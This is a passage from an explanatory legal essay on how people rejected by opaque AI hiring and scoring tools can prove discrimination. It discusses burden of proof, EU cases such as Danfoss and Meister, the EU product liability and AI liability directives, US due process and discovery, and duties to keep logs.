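The defendant would have to supply the last three, but this would reveal much less than handing over the model. A claimant with a good expert could manage the computing, and this removes one of the strongest practical objections to such claims. The evidence so far comes from small experiments on artificial data, in which the formula held even when some of its assumptions did not. It also covers only one measure of fairness and one of performance, and a judge might be reluctant to rely on a curve extrapolated from seven small models when the legal question concerns a practice the employer could really have adopted.

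The method suits a model trained to predict job performance better than it suits the logistics company's tool. The developer trained the tool's model on general text, so there is no sample of past payroll staff to train the small models on. A simpler option is for the applicant's expert to remove names and dates from the CVs, substitute another model, or rewrite the prompt to tell the model to disregard gaps. The expert could then score the same 240 applications again with an afternoon's computing. If twelve women reached the top twenty instead of six, the applicant would have a concrete alternative with less impact.

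She would still have to show that the new ranking picks payroll administrators just as well. If the company never checked whether its scores predict good work, she has nothing to compare the new ranking with. Under the rule Congress wrote in 1991, the company should already have lost by then because it failed to show that its tool was job-related. But if a court presumed the tool was job-related, the same missing evidence would count against her.

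## Who bears the cost when the reasons are missing

When neither side can establish a fact, a court still has to decide the case, and the burden of proof determines which side loses. If the payroll applicant has to prove why the model gave her 61 and nobody can find out, the logistics company wins, but if the company has to prove that her sex played no part, it loses. Opacity therefore blocks a remedy only where the law requires the affected person to prove something that nobody can know.

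Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention several proposals to ease this burden on people harmed by AI. Under a rebuttable presumption, the claimant proves something easier and the court infers the rest unless the defendant disproves it. A full reversal makes the defendant disprove the claim from the start. Strict liability makes whoever runs a risky activity pay for the harm it causes, even if they did nothing wrong. It would help the applicant least, because she would still have to show that the model marked her down for being a woman.

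### A pay system nobody could follow

EU equality law uses a presumption that goes back to a Danish wage dispute, which the Czech government's office (Úřad vlády ČR) summarises in *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*. Danfoss paid its staff individual supplements that depended partly on mobility, training and seniority. A union sued on behalf of two women and showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average. It argued that it could not prove more, because no woman could work out why her pay differed from that of a man doing the same work.

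The CJEU ruled in 1989 that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", a woman need only show that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that it does not discriminate. The court reasoned that averages were all an employee could establish under such a system, so requiring more proof would leave her without effective protection. It had already condemned a recruitment system because its lack of transparency prevented national courts from supervising it.

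The court also considered how Danfoss could justify its criteria. The company could defend using training, or "mobility" in the sense of willingness to work variable hours in different places, by showing that it mattered for the particular job. If "mobility" meant the quality of someone's work, the company could not justify it, because the court found it inconceivable that women's work should generally be worse. Length of service needed no special justification, since experience usually helps people do their jobs better. The logistics company might cite this to defend marking down employment gaps. In 2006, however, the court added that an employer must justify even length of service if an employee raises serious doubts about whether it matters for the job.

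Danfoss could presumably have explained its pay supplements, but a company that uses a language model may be unable to explain a score. That inability should not help the company, because the ruling was based on what the employee could find out. A rejected applicant can find out even less about a model than the two women could about their wages.

### An employer that would not answer

The second case is closer to the payroll applicant's. Galina Meister, a Russian systems engineer born in 1961, applied to a German company that wanted an experienced software developer. The company rejected her, published a similar advertisement and rejected her again, without an interview or a reason either time. She suspected that the company had discriminated against her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin. She sued for compensation and asked to see the file of the person the company had hired, to show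 that she was better qualified.

In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Meister, a job applicant, had no right to the information the employer had refused to give her. An applicant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and only then does the employer have to prove that there was none. But the employer's refusal to give her any information could be one of those facts. The German courts could also consider statistics, and the fact that the company did not dispute her qualifications yet had twice failed to invite her to an interview.

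The CJEU left the decision to the German courts, and the Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013. An employer's silence can therefore strengthen a case that has other evidence, but an applicant is unlikely to win on silence alone.

### What the payroll applicant could do in Europe

Suppose the logistics company is in the EU and, as in the earlier example, 6 women and 14 men reached the top twenty from equal numbers of applicants. The applicant could argue that a language model's ranking is at least as opaque as the supplements at Danfoss, so the company should have to prove that it didn't discriminate. A court would probably want figures from several vacancies before it agreed.

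The payroll applicant's main difficulty is getting the figures. The Danish union had wage data, but she has only her own rejection, and Meister's case gives her no right to other people's files. If the company ignores her letters, she can ask the court to count its silence against it. A well-advised company would reply that a tool had scored every application and that hers ranked 74th. It would then not have refused *all* information, but she still wouldn't know what lowered her score.

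A paired test would help her more. Her expert's runs suggested a man's name would have raised her chances, but not that it would probably have got her the interview, so they would probably not satisfy an American court that required but-for causation. In Europe, the same result should establish a presumption of discrimination if more runs confirmed it. The company would then have to prove that her sex had no influence on its decision, which her test results would make very hard.

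Whether she would otherwise have got the job then mainly affects how much she receives. German law caps compensation at three months' pay for an applicant who would not have been hired even in a fair selection. The CJEU accepted such a cap in 1997, on the basis that the employer has to prove that she would not have been hired. This could also help the lorry driver, whose missing licence might limit what she receives but would not necessarily defeat her claim.

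An employer can meet its burden without interpreting the model. If the applicant relies only on statistics, the logistics company could rerun all 240 applications under men's and women's names and show that the names made no consistent difference. That would answer a claim that the model responds to names, though not a claim that it penalises women indirectly through their career breaks. The company would have to justify that effect. If it couldn't explain how the model treats career breaks, it would have to show that the scores as a whole predict good payroll work.

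### Product liability rules that leave out discrimination

The European Parliament and Council addressed opacity most directly in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a law on defective products. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Its preamble confirms that software is a product even if customers rent it over the internet, and that AI developers count as manufacturers. If a later update substantially changes an older product, it counts as a new product.

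An injured person must in principle prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents and present them in a form that is easy to understand. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing.

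The directive also lets the court presume what she cannot prove:

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer withheld evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules, including any that require it to keep logs | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
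| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The last one suits language models particularly well, because the preamble's example of excessive difficulty is a claimant who could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that proof is too difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain which features of the system cause it. She then needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability.

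None of this will normally help the payroll applicant, because the directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. The preamble states that discrimination and purely economic loss do not by themselves trigger liability. If her rejection led to a medically recognised depression, she could try to claim for the illness, but she would have to persuade a court that a biased hiring tool lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Compensation would cover losses from the illness, such as the cost of treatment, but not the salary of the job she didn't get.

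The same vendor could therefore face a presumption of defect if its warehouse robot broke a woman's leg, but not if its hiring tool rejected her because of her sex. She can still rely on equality law, because the directive leaves other liability rules intact, but equality law does not give her the directive's right to disclosure.

### The directive that would have covered hiring

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law for harm outside product liability. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* summarises the proposal's two main elements: courts would have presumed a causal link in certain cases, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. In its announcement, reproduced in VLAIO's *New liability rules on products and AI* on a Flemish government website, the Commission named discrimination in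 AI-assisted recruitment as a case where compensation would become easier to get.

The presumption would probably have added little for discrimination claims, because equality law already provides one. The power to order disclosure would have been more useful, because it concerns the kind of information Meister could not demand.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI liability directive from consideration* quotes its reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The European Parliament was divided. A study for its legal affairs committee had recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose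 AI, while its internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

The argument resumed in the European Parliament a year later. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted liability rules for AI companies, and that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

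Product liability law already covers damage from exploding chargers, and it will cover similar damage from AI products, but not discrimination. An applicant who suspects discrimination has a limited right to an explanation under the AI Act, but no right to compensation.

### When an authority cannot give its reasons

People refused something by a public authority often have a remedy that doesn't require them to prove discrimination. EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions, and the EU courts can annul a decision that lacks adequate reasons without deciding whether it was correct. Many national systems have similar rules for their own authorities. A person who wins this way usually gets a new decision, which may be another refusal. Some countries, including Germany, also let an authority supply missing reasons after someone challenges the decision.

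American courts are stricter about late reasons. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. A court can also reject a decision because the agency gave false reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back the government's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the official explanation seemed contrived. A federal agency would risk the same result if it refused a benefit because of a score and had a chatbot write a legal opinion to justify the refusal. But the claimant would first have to discover how the agency had produced the opinion.

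The US Constitution adds a right to due process, which includes notice of the reasons for certain decisions and a chance to contest them. *Position* (Rane, 2025) describes *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), in which adults with developmental disabilities sued the state of Idaho after a statistical tool cut the budgets that let them live in their communities. The state called the tool a trade secret, but the court rejected that claim. It also held that the budget notices violated due process, because people could hardly tell why their budgets had fallen and so could not effectively challenge the cuts.

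The details that came out showed that the state had built the tool on only 733 records after discarding more than half of its data. The state itself estimated that 15% of people would get an inadequate budget, and it had never checked whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily.

Rane concludes that current AI is incompatible with due process. Due process entitles people to know why an authority decided against them, and even the developers of a large model cannot say why it produced a particular output, so Rane thinks more transparency would not solve the problem. This argument is convincing when a benefits authority lets a language model decide, but less so when officials use a model to find relevant documents and then decide for reasons they can state themselves. The Idaho case does not establish Rane's stronger claim, because the tool was much simpler than a language model and the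 state could have explained more than it did.

Due process offers limited protection against discrimination. It binds public authorities but not private employers, and it protects first-time applicants less clearly than people who already have a benefit or a secure public job.

### Houston's teachers and Eric Loomis

Houston's school district rated its teachers with software that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss those with low ratings. The vendor kept the calculation secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers objected that they could not check whether their scores were correct, and a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial.

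The judge did not order the vendor to reveal its software. He reasoned that when a public body bases such important decisions on algorithms too secret to satisfy due process, the proper remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. No teacher had to prove that a score was wrong. But the judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including one about equal treatment.

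Eric Loomis had lost a similar argument a year earlier, when he challenged the use of the COMPAS score in his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he could not see how the tool weighed his data, but thought it was enough that he could check the data, which came from his own answers and public records. The court also reasoned that the score was only one of several considerations and that the judge would have passed the same sentence without it.

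The cases conflict less than they appear to. The teachers could lose their jobs over their scores, whereas the court found that Loomis's score had not determined his sentence. But the Wisconsin court's first reason would be a poor guide to language models. The payroll applicant could confirm every date in her CV and still not know that the model treated her gap more harshly because she was a woman. The court's second reason gives officials an incentive to mention other considerations whenever they use a score, even if those considerations made no difference.

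An exact rerun of the calculation would have largely satisfied teachers who feared their scores were miscalculated, but someone who fears that a language model's score is discriminatory also needs permission to change the inputs.

### ChatGPT and the cancelled grants

ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports a May 2026 ruling against mass cancellations of federal grants by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. DOGE staff had earlier described using ChatGPT and keywords about diversity to choose which grants to cut. The judge found that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics.

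*Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026), from the American Historical Association, explains that the association and its fellow plaintiffs used sworn testimony and internal records to show how DOGE staff had cancelled humanities grants. They did not need evidence from ChatGPT's weights. People who use a chatbot to make a decision can testify about what they asked it and what they did with the answers. This kind of evidence is most useful when someone wanted the discriminatory result. The logistics company's recruiter could answer every question honestly without revealing the effect of the applicant's name, because he knows nothing about it.

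### Getting the evidence from an American opponent

The historians got this evidence through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. It is much broader than what most European courts offer. An American claimant often has to prove more than a European one, but has better means of getting the evidence.

If the payroll applicant sued in a US federal court, she could demand the prompt, the logs and the other applicants' scores from the company. The federal rules would also entitle her to "test, or sample" electronic information, which would give her a good argument for having altered CVs run through the tool. She could subpoena the vendor and the AI developer for material even if she had not sued them. The judge would limit requests whose cost was out of proportion to the case.

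Trade secrets are not automatically exempt from discovery. Courts usually issue a protective order that lets only the lawyers and independent experts see the material and bars them from using it outside the case. The EU court took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when it told companies to show disputed secrets to the authority or the court.

Discovery still comes too late for many people. A claimant must generally allege plausible facts and survive an early request to dismiss the case before she gets it. Even then, she may not get some material, such as Workday's bias tests in Mobley's case.

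The evidence may also have disappeared. A company has to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses electronic records that can't be replaced, a federal court can act to offset the disadvantage to the applicant. But the court may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the company lost them intending to deprive the applicant of them. A vendor that replaces its model in a routine upgrade will rarely have had that intent. An applicant who suspects discrimination should therefore write to the company early, ask it to preserve the model version and the logs, and keep a copy of the letter.

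### Duties to keep logs

A duty to keep records from the start would make much of this unnecessary. Several already exist or are on their way:

| Rule | What companies must keep | Minimum period | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for private employers | Job applications and other hiring records they made or kept | One year, or until a discrimination complaint is resolved | In force |
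| California's employment regulations | Data from automated decision systems as well as applications | Four years | In force since October 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Logs that high-risk systems generate automatically | Six months | Postponed until December 2027 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the amendments that caused the delay, describes them as simplifications that maintain the Act's main provisions. But the delay hurts a rejected applicant, because until it ends the Act doesn't oblige a vendor to record anything about how its tool scored her.

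Six months may be long enough if the applicant acts quickly. In Germany, for example, she normally has to make her claim in writing within two months of the rejection, which would alert the company while the logs still existed. The content of the logs is a bigger problem. For most high-risk systems, the AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but it does not list what they must contain. A vendor might record that it scored application number 74 at a certain time but leave out what an expert would need to rerun the decision.

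Equality law could provide an incentive that the logging rules lack. The product liability directive presumes a defect if a product cannot keep legally required logs. Courts hearing discrimination claims have no such express rule, but they could treat missing logs much like the refusal to answer Meister, as one fact that supports a presumption of discrimination.

### If you cannot explain it, you lose

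Some would go further and make a company lose whenever it cannot explain a decision that someone plausibly challenges as discriminatory. The company chose the tool, profits from it, and can negotiate with the vendor for logs and tests, which an applicant cannot do. The rule seems clearly fair when the company could have recorded the missing information, such as the model version. It is harder to justify when nobody could have provided the information, such as how the weights produced a score of 61. The best argument for the rule in that case is that somebody has to bear the risk, and the applicant neither chose it nor gains from it.

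One objection is that the rule would punish useful tools. A model might treat women better than the recruiters it replaced, and a company that feared losing every case might go back to the recruiters, who are opaque too. An innocent company could also face suspicion by chance. Suppose that its model is completely unbiased, and that investigators compare four pairs of groups in each of ten types of job. At the usual 5% threshold, they should expect two of the 40 comparisons to look significant. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that at least one does is

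1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

A sensible rule would require more than one unfavourable figure before the burden of proof shifts to the company, as the CJEU did when it asked for a relatively large number of employees. It would also let the company clear itself with paired tests, which are easy to run for anyone who already has access to the tool.

More seriously, the rule could reward companies for inventing explanations. If a company loses when it has no explanation, it will produce one, and a language model can write a plausible explanation for any score in seconds. A company that admits it doesn't know would then do worse than one that carelessly forwards the model's rationale. Courts could reduce this risk by accepting an explanation only if tests support it. For instance, a company that attributes a low score to the gap should have to show that filling the gap raises the score, and that the same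 gap lowers a man's score by as much.

It would be better still to drop the demand for an explanation and rule against the company if it cannot show that its decision was fair. European equality law requires the employer to prove that there was no discrimination, and a well-written rationale does not prove that. The logistics company would need records and test results, which are harder to invent than a rationale and which it can produce without understanding the model's weights. The company could still choose which tests to present, so the applicant's expert should be able to run some of her own.

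Shifting the burden of proof makes a claim cheaper to prove, which may persuade more lawyers to take one on, but no rule about the burden helps people who never get to court. Even if the payroll applicant knows that a model scored her, a lawyer and an expert could cost more than the three months' pay she might win. Meister pursued her case as far as the EU's highest court and still received nothing.

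In the Danfoss case, a union sued for the two women and produced the wage figures. Public equality bodies can play a similar role. In 2008 the CJEU ruled on a Belgian equality body's case against an employer who had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants. No rejected applicant had complained, but the court held that EU law allows countries to permit such claims. An equality body could test a vendor's hiring tool before anyone suspects it of discrimination, and one successful case could protect applicants to every company that rents the tool. The body would need money for the tests and a legal right of access to the tool, since a vendor that has not been sued has little reason to grant access.
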